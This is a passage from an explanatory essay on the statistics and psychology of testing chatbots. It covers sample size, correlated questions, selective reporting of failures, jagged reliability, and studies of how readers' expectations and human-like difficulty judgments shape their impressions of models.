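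Researchers can ask each question several times and average the results. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the typical random error), but further repeats can remove at most two thirds of the original variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so only asking more questions reduces it. Asking ten questions ten times each is therefore much less informative than asking a hundred questions once.

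Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against using it to gain precision. Suppose the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true/false questions. At a temperature of zero, each answer is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The variance between questions is then 1/4, the same variance the tester would get from one random answer to each question.

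### Questions that fail together

All these figures assume independent questions, but follow-up questions in a conversation aren't independent, because earlier replies stay in the prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that 15 models performed 39% worse on average in simulated conversations where the user's instructions were incomplete at first than when given one complete instruction. The models often made assumptions early, relied on them too heavily, and did not recover after making a mistake. These were generation tasks, so the drop may not be the same size for factual questions, but a conversation about facts can go wrong in the same way.

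Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this problem, because people in the same household or village also tend to give similar answers. If each conversation contains *m* questions, and results within a conversation have a correlation of *r*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. When *r* is 0, answers in the same conversation are no more alike than answers from different conversations. When *r* is 1, the answers in each conversation are all right or all wrong, so each conversation counts as one question.

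If forty questions are split evenly among four conversations, and answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The forty questions then give about as much information as 11 independent ones. If all forty answers are right, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 24%, compared with 7% for forty independent questions. Four conversations with this correlation can never give more information than about 13 independent questions (4/0.3), however long they are. Starting a new conversation for each question takes a few clicks and removes the influence of earlier replies.

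The 0.3 is an assumption, and measurements from other settings vary widely. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured 66 properties of the text at each turn of 202 conversations between chatbots and five German-speaking users. The correlation between one turn and the next ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, depending on the property. At 0.93, 11,639 pairs of turns were worth only about 435 independent observations, but that correlation came from running totals, which resemble their previous values by construction. Schessl also didn't measure whether answers were right, so the study doesn't give a value of *r* for factual questions.

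Questions can still be related when each is asked in a new conversation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of test questions sharing a source. One test consisted of school maths problems made from templates by filling in different names and numbers. For a small maths model, the correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. A score from 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, nominal 95% error bars that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

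In a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects, results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found a similar range in reading tests with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the error bar three times as wide in one test and only 10% wider in another.

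For grouped questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the test results themselves. Bowyer and colleagues found that these also fail in small samples, where only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups worked well. Qiu more recently recommended estimating the correlation from earlier results before choosing the questions. On the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical variation for 119 others to within 3%, provided that the tasks came from at least two projects. Someone testing a chatbot at home rarely has earlier results, so it helps to draw questions from many sources. For example, twenty questions about twenty historical events reveal more about a model's knowledge of history than twenty about the Congress of Vienna.

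### The failures that reach readers

A tester who asks 60 questions of a model with a 5% error rate has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, the model will get three of the 60 questions wrong. If the tester then posts those three and leaves out the 57 right answers, readers see a model that fails every time, even though nobody lied or asked an unfair question.

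The effect grows with the number of testers. If a hundred people each put 60 questions to a model that is wrong once in a thousand times, they will find about six failures in total, enough for a memorable article. Impressive successes reach the public in the same way. A model that solves 5% of hard problems has about a 95% chance of solving at least one of sixty.

The number of questions asked therefore matters more than the examples themselves. Suppose a model's error rate is either 5% or 20%. A tester who asks 60 questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure at the lower rate and an almost 100% chance at the higher rate, so a report of some failure favours the higher rate by only 1.05 to 1. A report of exactly three failures in 60 favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Hofstadter's nine answers came without the total number of questions asked.

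Hands-on probing adds a further bias, because testers choose each question after seeing the last reply. They tend to stay with the kinds of question the model gets wrong and move on from those it answers well. This finds mistakes efficiently, but the share of wrong answers in such a session overstates the model's error rate. Stopping at the first mistake also biases the result, because the session then always ends in a failure, however rare failures are.

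Selected examples can still support a claim that a failure exists. One invented quotation refutes the claim that a model never invents quotations, however long the tester searched for it. The tester should publish the exact prompt and settings and report how often the failure recurs, so that others can check it. If the failure is serious, a developer may only need to know that it exists before fixing it. In a product that gives a million answers a day, a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers occurs a thousand times a day.

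A claim about how often a model fails needs a count of all the questions asked, a rule for choosing them that doesn't depend on the answers, and an error bar. A writer who says that a model "often" or "usually" fails, or that it "can't be trusted", is making such a claim, even if they offer only examples. A tester can estimate a failure rate and look for failures in the same session by writing twenty questions in advance, scoring the answers, and only then starting to explore. The twenty questions give a rough rate, as long as the tester doesn't add in results from the exploration.

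### Jaggedness

A single error rate can also hide large differences between topics. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how language models are highly reliable on some tasks but unreliable on others that people would consider similar.

A model that is wrong on half the questions in one topic out of ten and always right on the other nine has an overall error rate of 5%. A tester who picks one topic at random and asks twenty questions about it will see a perfect score at least 90% of the time. Drawing the twenty questions at random from all ten topics lowers the chance of a perfect score to 36%, and asking two on each topic lowers it to 25%. Two right answers still show very little about a topic. To bring the 95% upper confidence limit on each topic's error rate down to 14%, the tester would need twenty right answers per topic, or 200 in all.

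*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why users and testers can get different impressions of the same system. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. These numbers follow a random walk along the line, so answers tend to differ more between tasks that are further apart.

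The AI system knows the exact answers at certain places, which Gans calls knowledge points, scattered at random along the line. In the gaps between them it has to guess, and its best guess lies on a straight line between the two nearest known answers. If a task is at a distance *a* from the knowledge point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

error = *ab* / (*a* + *b*)

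The error is zero at a knowledge point and greatest in the middle of a gap. The average error over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose pylons are the knowledge points. Its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

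0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A person who arrives at a random place is more likely to land in a long gap because long gaps take up more room. A walker who considers an average of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge on the engineer's figure but not on the correct one. When knowledge points are scattered at random, the effect is larger, and the average gap a user meets is twice the ordinary average. A test with one question from each gap would then show half the error that users experience.

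Adding knowledge evenly reduces the error without making it more even. If developers double the number of pylons evenly, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. But the experienced average falls to 3.4 metres, which is well within the walker's limit. Gans's result that jaggedness persists as knowledge grows is therefore about *relative* unevenness, and failures can still become rare. The result also depends on where developers add knowledge. One extra pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span cuts the experienced average over that 10-metre stretch from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6.

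These results are theoretical and rest on strong assumptions. Gans doesn't test any language model and describes the aim as a tractable benchmark, "not literal realism". Real tasks don't lie along a line, most answers aren't numbers, and no one can locate a model's knowledge points. The assumption that matters most for testers is that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. People may ask more about popular subjects, which training text also covers best. They would then spend more of their time on short spans, and the paradox would weaken or reverse. Even without these assumptions, an average over topics differs from an average over the questions people actually ask. A tester who wants the second average should draw questions at random from real use, such as their own queries from the past month.

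### Learning where a model is reliable

A user who knew where a system was reliable could use it there and avoid it elsewhere. In Gans's model, this knowledge makes even a system too unreliable for general use worth having. Real users have to learn where the system is reliable by checking its answers, and Gans also analyses how quickly they can do so.

The user in this part of the model begins with a belief that similar tasks have similar reliability. Each check gives a noisy reading of the error at one place and some information about places nearby. The user always checks next wherever they are least certain. After *t* checks, the uncertainty at the least understood place satisfies

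remaining uncertainty ≤ 4 × noise × γₜ / (*t* − *t*₀)

Here γₜ is the most information that any *t* checks could provide about the whole map, and *t*₀ is the number of checks needed to reduce the greatest uncertainty to the noise level. If tasks differ in only a few ways, as in a fixed workflow with standard forms, γₜ grows slowly and the uncertainty soon falls. If they differ in many ways, each check provides less information about the rest of the map, and γₜ grows much faster.

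The inequality sets an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains, so it guarantees a minimum pace of learning for this method of checking. It doesn't prove that no one could learn faster, although Gans calls it "a speed limit on mastery". It does support the more modest conclusion that a user can't count on learning quickly when the range of tasks is wide. The analysis also assumes that people deliberately test the system where they trust it least, which is optimistic.

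People who rely on a system for work tend to do the opposite. They give it the tasks it has handled well and stop trying the others, which leads to what Gans calls the abstention trap. If a new version improves on the tasks they gave up on, they see no evidence of it and keep their old judgment.

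## How testers judge the answers they read

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester marks each answer correctly. The Gizmodo journalist could check the answer about Eisenhower's film against the projectionist's log, but most people who question a chatbot have no such record. They may not know the subject well enough to spot a mistake, and a long or confident answer can seem better than it is. What they have read about the model beforehand can also affect their judgment.

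### What marking errors do to a score

Suppose a tester notices a share *d* of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. A model with a true error rate of *e* will then appear to have this one:

apparent error rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the tester notices half of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones, a model that is wrong 20% of the time appears to be wrong 14% of the time, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong about 7% of the time. The real gap of 15 points shrinks to less than 7. By Miller's formula, comparing these two models reliably takes about 72 questions per model with perfect marking, and about 320 per model with this tester.

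Asking more questions helps a tester compare two models only if the tester is equally good at spotting both models' mistakes. Suppose one model writes persuasively and is wrong 30% of the time, but the tester notices only 40% of its errors. The other writes plainly and is wrong 20% of the time, and the tester notices 80% of its errors. If the tester never marks a correct answer as wrong, the first model appears to be wrong 12% of the time and the second 16%. The tester would rate the worse model higher, and asking more questions would only make them more confident in that mistaken result.

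Some evidence suggests that *d* can be low on difficult questions, where it matters most. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people frequently overlooked larger chat models' errors on such questions, which earlier models had more often avoided answering. They tested models of the GPT-4 generation and older.

### Readers who cannot check

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. They recruited 301 people in the United States, most without specialist knowledge of the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and OpenAI's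 GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer, a number the participants never saw. They compared the two sets of probabilities using a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

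| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to the readers.

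In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so overruling it made the results slightly worse. An expert would presumably do better, but a tester who questions a model about medicine, law and chess is an expert in few of those subjects.

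Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions so that the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. The models got only 50–55% of the multiple-choice questions right, and someone used to easier questions would reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers' judgments were a much poorer guide to which answers were right than the models' own probabilities were.

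### Length and tone

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Some were about 100 words long, others were about 30, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The researchers also told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the probability the models had assigned to the answer.

Readers trusted confident wording more, and they trusted longer explanations more. The extra length didn't help them judge. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that the researchers' statistical test favoured attributing to chance. (Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the tone no longer had any connection with how likely the answer was to be right.)

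GPT-3.5 answered one of the physics questions correctly but gave wrong explanations for its answer. The question asks what two carts have in common immediately after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 chose velocity. When told to sound sure and be brief, it explained that velocity is conserved in collisions, when in fact momentum is. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they are stuck together. Its reason changed to suit the tone the researchers had requested. A reader who remembers some school physics would notice both mistakes, but other readers have little except the tone to judge by.

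Tone can help readers if it depends on the model's probabilities. The researchers reanalysed their data, keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "not sure" with a low probability. In these cases readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. The readers' own answers didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them a better one.

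A tester can avoid much of the effect of length by marking the final answer before reading the explanation. Forbidding explanations would be a mistake, because it might make a model appear to know less than it does. Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled more facts when they could write out intermediate steps.

### Expectations set before the first prompt

People who test a new model have usually read something about it first. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this affects testers' impressions. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4.

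Before starting, each participant read a page that gave the model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page could describe any of the three models from the same company, regardless of which one the participant was using. Someone using GPT-3.5 could read that it was GPT-5, or the reverse. The researchers gave every combination of real and described model to nine people. In total, 54 participants read a description that overstated their model, 54 read one that understated it and 54 read an accurate one.

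Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They had the chatbot generate an image resembling a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Before and after the session, they rated how useful and easy to use the chatbot was on a five-point scale, and how intelligent it was on a seven-point scale. The ratings before use were:

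| Description of the model | Useful and easy to use (1–5) | Intelligent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The differences between the top and bottom rows are statistically significant on both scales. About four fifths of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the understated descriptions. People who read a flattering description rated the model's intelligence only 0.13 points higher than those who read an accurate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

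After the session, ratings had fallen among people given an overstated description, risen among those given an understated one, and fallen slightly among those given an accurate one. The more a description had misled people, the more their ratings changed. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but didn't fully close. They don't give the size of the remaining gap or test whether it could be due to chance.

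If a gap did remain, it is more striking than it sounds. A description can't overstate the best model in a family or understate the worst, so two thirds of the people with an overstated description were using the weakest model in its family, and two thirds of those with an understated one were using the strongest. If the ratings after use had depended only on how capable the models were, the order of the groups should have reversed.

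Experience with chatbots didn't detectably protect people from the effects of the description. The researchers ran eight tests of whether these effects depended on how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they felt with them, and found no significant difference in any. The margins of error are wide enough that a moderate difference is still possible, and people who use chatbots often may not have practiced checking their answers.

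The descriptions also changed how people worked. In the task with the letters, people who thought they had a strong model sent more messages, kept them shorter, and submitted phrases closer to the chatbot's wording. People who thought they had a weak one wrote longer messages and built more on its suggestions. Yet the description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which improved with the model's actual capability.

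### What moved people's impressions

The researchers then looked for what predicted the *change* in each person's ratings. They expressed everything in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. A coefficient of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their ratings by half a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
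|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in confidence in working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two figures for quality are not statistically significant, but the other four are. The result for expectations is fairly predictable, since people who have just reported after each task that the chatbot exceeded their expectations will probably also report a better opinion of it. The result for quality is more surprising. The descriptions had no connection with which model was running, so people who happened to get good results should, on average, have been pleasantly surprised.

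But the measure of quality was weak. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters. The humans agreed with one another no better, which suggests that the tasks were hard to mark. Random marking errors can hide a real relationship. Even without them, a coefficient of 0.11 from 162 people has a margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.27, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest influence of quality. Participants also had little chance to notice differences between the six models in the image task, because the models only wrote instructions for a single image generator that drew all the pictures.

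The study covers a single session, with the tasks always in the same order. The effects on behaviour were clearest in the last task, which was also the most open-ended, so the design can't show whether the task's position or its open-endedness explains the difference. None of the tasks had a factual answer that could be marked right or wrong. The results therefore apply most directly to people who judge a chatbot clever or stupid after an hour of talking to it. They apply much less to someone who checks twenty dates against an encyclopedia, because the chatbot's reputation doesn't affect whether a date is correct.

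When marking needs judgment, the tester can hide the model's name. A friend could paste in answers from two models without labels, and the tester could write down what a good answer must contain before reading either. Morabito and colleagues recommend concealing the model's identity, or at least recording what people expected. They also point out that a distinctive style can reveal which model wrote an answer.

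### What satisfaction does record

Ratings are still related to how well a conversation went. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, 194 of them with a usable transcript. The average rating was 4.19. Conversations without an observed failure averaged 4.54, and the 45 with one averaged 3.02, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations.

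The method guarantees part of this gap, because the researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the conversation hadn't achieved its goal. A low rating could therefore be the reason for recording a failure. The two averages show that students' ratings agree with their own accounts, but not how often students were satisfied with a wrong answer.

Breaking the failures down by type is more informative:

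| Type of failure | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction for unclear reasons | 11 | 3.18 |
| False or invented information | 7 | 3.57 |

(The other two failures were a task ChatGPT couldn't do and a request for sources that it met badly.)

Students seem to have minded false information less than being misunderstood, although seven conversations are too few to be sure. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, noted that ChatGPT "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", and rated the conversation a 4. Another asked for 25 reputable sources, found four of them useful, and also rated the conversation a 4. A satisfied user may therefore have noticed the errors and still found the answer useful. It is sensible to judge a tool this way, but the resulting ratings are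 a poor measure of what a model knows.

Ojewale and colleagues treat the seven cases of false information as a minimum, because students wouldn't report a false answer they believed. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so 45 out of 194 isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

The reports suggest that follow-up messages are a warning sign that testers can spot without expert knowledge. Students reported failures in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12% of those with a single question. A long session can be a series of attempts to fix the first answer, even when it looks productive.

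### Whether longer use corrects the impression

Three short tasks may be too few for people to form an accurate opinion. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied people with much more practice. The researchers, at the organisation METR, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects to which the programmers had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

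The programmers' average forecast implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the study, they put the figure at 80 minutes. The measured figure was 119 minutes, with a margin of error from 102 to 139. Many hours of work had corrected only 4 minutes of their 43-minute error.

The programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would be slow, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Each of them did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. Some also said that working with AI took less effort,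 which they may have mistaken for working faster.

The slowdown is out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both margins of error include no change (METR, 2026). METR also considers the results unreliable, because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR now thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025.

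If AI now saves programmers time, one who wrongly believed in 2025 that it did may be right today without having become any better at judging this. The mismatch between felt and measured speed therefore matters even after the tools have changed. METR still warns that programmers' own reports of very large gains can be "quite unreliable".

METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken too long without AI. But to answer the question, people still have to imagine their work without AI, which is the comparison the 16 programmers got wrong.

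People who look up facts may get even less correction than programmers do, because faulty code often fails when someone runs it, while a wrong date can go unnoticed for years. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 500 factual questions in a year, 10% of the answers are wrong, and only one wrong answer in ten is ever discovered. That person will have found five mistakes and may conclude that the chatbot is right 99% of the time. Checking 50 of the answers at random, including ones that seemed good, would on average also turn up five mistakes. That would give an estimated error rate of 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 4% to 21%, well above the 1% suggested by everyday use.

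## How people generalise from the answers they have seen

Even a tester who marks every answer correctly can ask only a few questions, and has to infer from the answers how the others would go. This usually works with people. A pupil who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly add fractions, so an examiner needn't check. Testers tend to reason about language models in the same way, although a model may fail questions that such a pupil would get right.

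### Why a few answers reveal so much about a person

The examiner assumes that a single ability governs how well someone does in a subject, and that everyone finds the same questions hard. Designers of school tests express this in a formula, which they call an item response model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The constant *a* sets how quickly the chance rises as ability increases.

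Suppose that *a* is 1.5, a strong pupil has an ability of 1 and a weak pupil has an ability of −1. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, the strong pupil's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−4.5)), or 99%, and the weak pupil's is 82%. On a hard question with a difficulty of 2, the chances are 18% and 1%. A right answer therefore favours the strong pupil by about 17 to 1 on the hard question, but by only 1.2 to 1 on the easy one. Wrong answers reveal more on the easy question, where they favour the weak pupil by about 17 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 on the hard question.

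An examiner who starts out thinking the two pupils are equally likely can use these odds to predict whether the pupil will correctly answer a third question with a difficulty of 0. Before seeing any answers, the examiner would put the chance at 50%.

| Answer seen | Predicted chance on the third question | Prediction if all three questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question, right | 78% | 70% |
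| Easy question, right | 53% | 70% |
| Hard question, wrong | 47% | 30% |
| Easy question, wrong | 22% | 30% |

The last column applies to a model for which all three questions are equally hard, regardless of how hard people find them. A tester who judges that model by human difficulty will overreact to a mistake on the easy question, but will err more by excusing a mistake on the hard question and dismissing a right answer to the easy one.

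Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They describe the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as a mixture:

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

At λ = 1, the person relies on human difficulty alone. The two economists show that the mixture can come from sensible reasoning. Someone with only a vague impression of what is hard for an AI should rely on what they know about people, and the vaguer the impression, the closer λ should be to 1, so the economists decline to call projection a bias. How much harm projection does depends on how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for the AI.

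### How well human difficulty predicts a model's mistakes

In August 2023 Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, averaging about 41 answers per problem. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from the easiest tenth to the hardest. Difficulty for humans explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

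That result came from one older model on one kind of test, and more recent work has found a closer match. *RIDE* (2025) compared difficulty ratings written for human solvers of maths problems with language models' average accuracy and found a rank correlation of −0.52. The models did worse on problems that people rated harder, but the ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. Their accuracy fell as people's ratings of difficulty rose, but their own confidence did not indicate which predictions were right.

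The match between what people and models find hard can also be better for hard tasks than for easy ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents, models that operate a computer themselves. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do so reliably.

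*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable relationship between human and model difficulty when models marked pupils' short answers. It measured human difficulty by how often two human markers disagreed, which can reflect a vague marking scheme as much as a hard question, so this is weaker evidence about factual questions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how AI generalises are far off because models lack processes that people depend on, such as monitoring and correcting their own work. This is a possible explanation rather than a measured result, and results from *RIDE* and *SciPredict* suggest that "far off" is too strong for some subjects.

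How hard people find a question is therefore a usable but rough guide to whether current models will answer it correctly. A tester who ignored it entirely would often make worse predictions than one who gave it a little weight.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested how strongly people project. They asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on the maths problems and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had got each one right. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

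On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, very close to its real score. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, while its actual score was about 80% at every level of difficulty. For every ten-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, their estimates fell by about three points for ChatGPT and almost seven for a person.

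Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths. The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that they projected only partly, but the researchers suspected that participants simply thought machines were better at maths. The researchers therefore looked at the tenth of the other group who were most optimistic about people, and found that their estimates had almost the same slope as the estimates for ChatGPT.

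In the next part, each participant estimated the chance of a right answer to one of the hardest problems, saw how ChatGPT (or the person) had done on a different problem, and then gave a new estimate. The problem they saw was either very easy or very hard for people. The researchers' regressions imply the following differences, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Estimates about ChatGPT | Estimates about a person |
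|---|---|---|
| Extra rise after a success on a hard problem instead of an easy one | 13 | 16 |
| Extra fall after a failure on an easy problem instead of a hard one | 5 | 11 |

Both effects for ChatGPT are statistically significant, but the effect of failures is small, with a margin of error from about 1 to 9 points. People in this experiment were more impressed by hard successes than put off by easy failures, although critics of language models often present a silly mistake on an easy question as especially damning.

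### Choosing when to use the AI

Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment to test whether wrong beliefs change people's decisions. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and after each choice they saw whether the one they picked had solved the problem. Half the problems were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard for people, who got 23% right. The AI got 66% right in both halves. Participants then decided who should answer ten more problems of each type.

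The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which gave an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. According to the researchers' theory, someone who fully projects won't settle on this choice, because after seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, they infer that it has more ability and must beat people on easy ones too.

The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants used an AI named "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others used what the instructions called a black box. With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% with the black box. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

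These percentages come from only 117 people, and the difference in best choices barely reached statistical significance. In an earlier sample of 309, participants also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. The researchers thought that many of these participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" and recruited the smaller sample. Participants also had little chance to notice from their results that giving the AI everything was a mistake, because it yields an expected 13.2 right answers, only 1.2 fewer than the best choice.

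### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

People also project onto a chatbot their own sense of which questions are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a collection of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question.

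The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand in that way. For example, one parent who asked which car seat to buy got advice on where in the car to install it, and another got advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer helped, but a person might make the first mistake. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but the mistakes differed in how reasonable they seemed.

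They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents five conversations each. The first three, all with useful answers, were the same for everyone. In the last two, 451 participants saw the more reasonable mistakes and 454 saw the stranger ones. Among those who saw the stranger mistakes, the estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further than among the others, and trust fell 75% further. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of this group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others.

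The evidence for an effect on the choice of link is fairly strong. The estimate of the effect on later use comes from about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the extra loss of trust unjustified, because users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. That shows only that the participants could have been too pessimistic about Dewey. Strange mistakes may still reveal something about other chatbots, and someone who has seen only five conversations can't know which kind they are dealing with. Strange mistakes may also do less harm, since a parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice at once. Testers who judge a model by its most absurd answers therefore focus on the errors that users can most easily catch.

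### Which questions seem related

Testers generalise from an answer to only some other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured which questions people see as connected. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two well-known tests of language models. The tasks range from law and literature to logic puzzles.

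In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. For example, a right answer about a television comedy doesn't affect how well people expect the model to do arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of examples of no change, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs.

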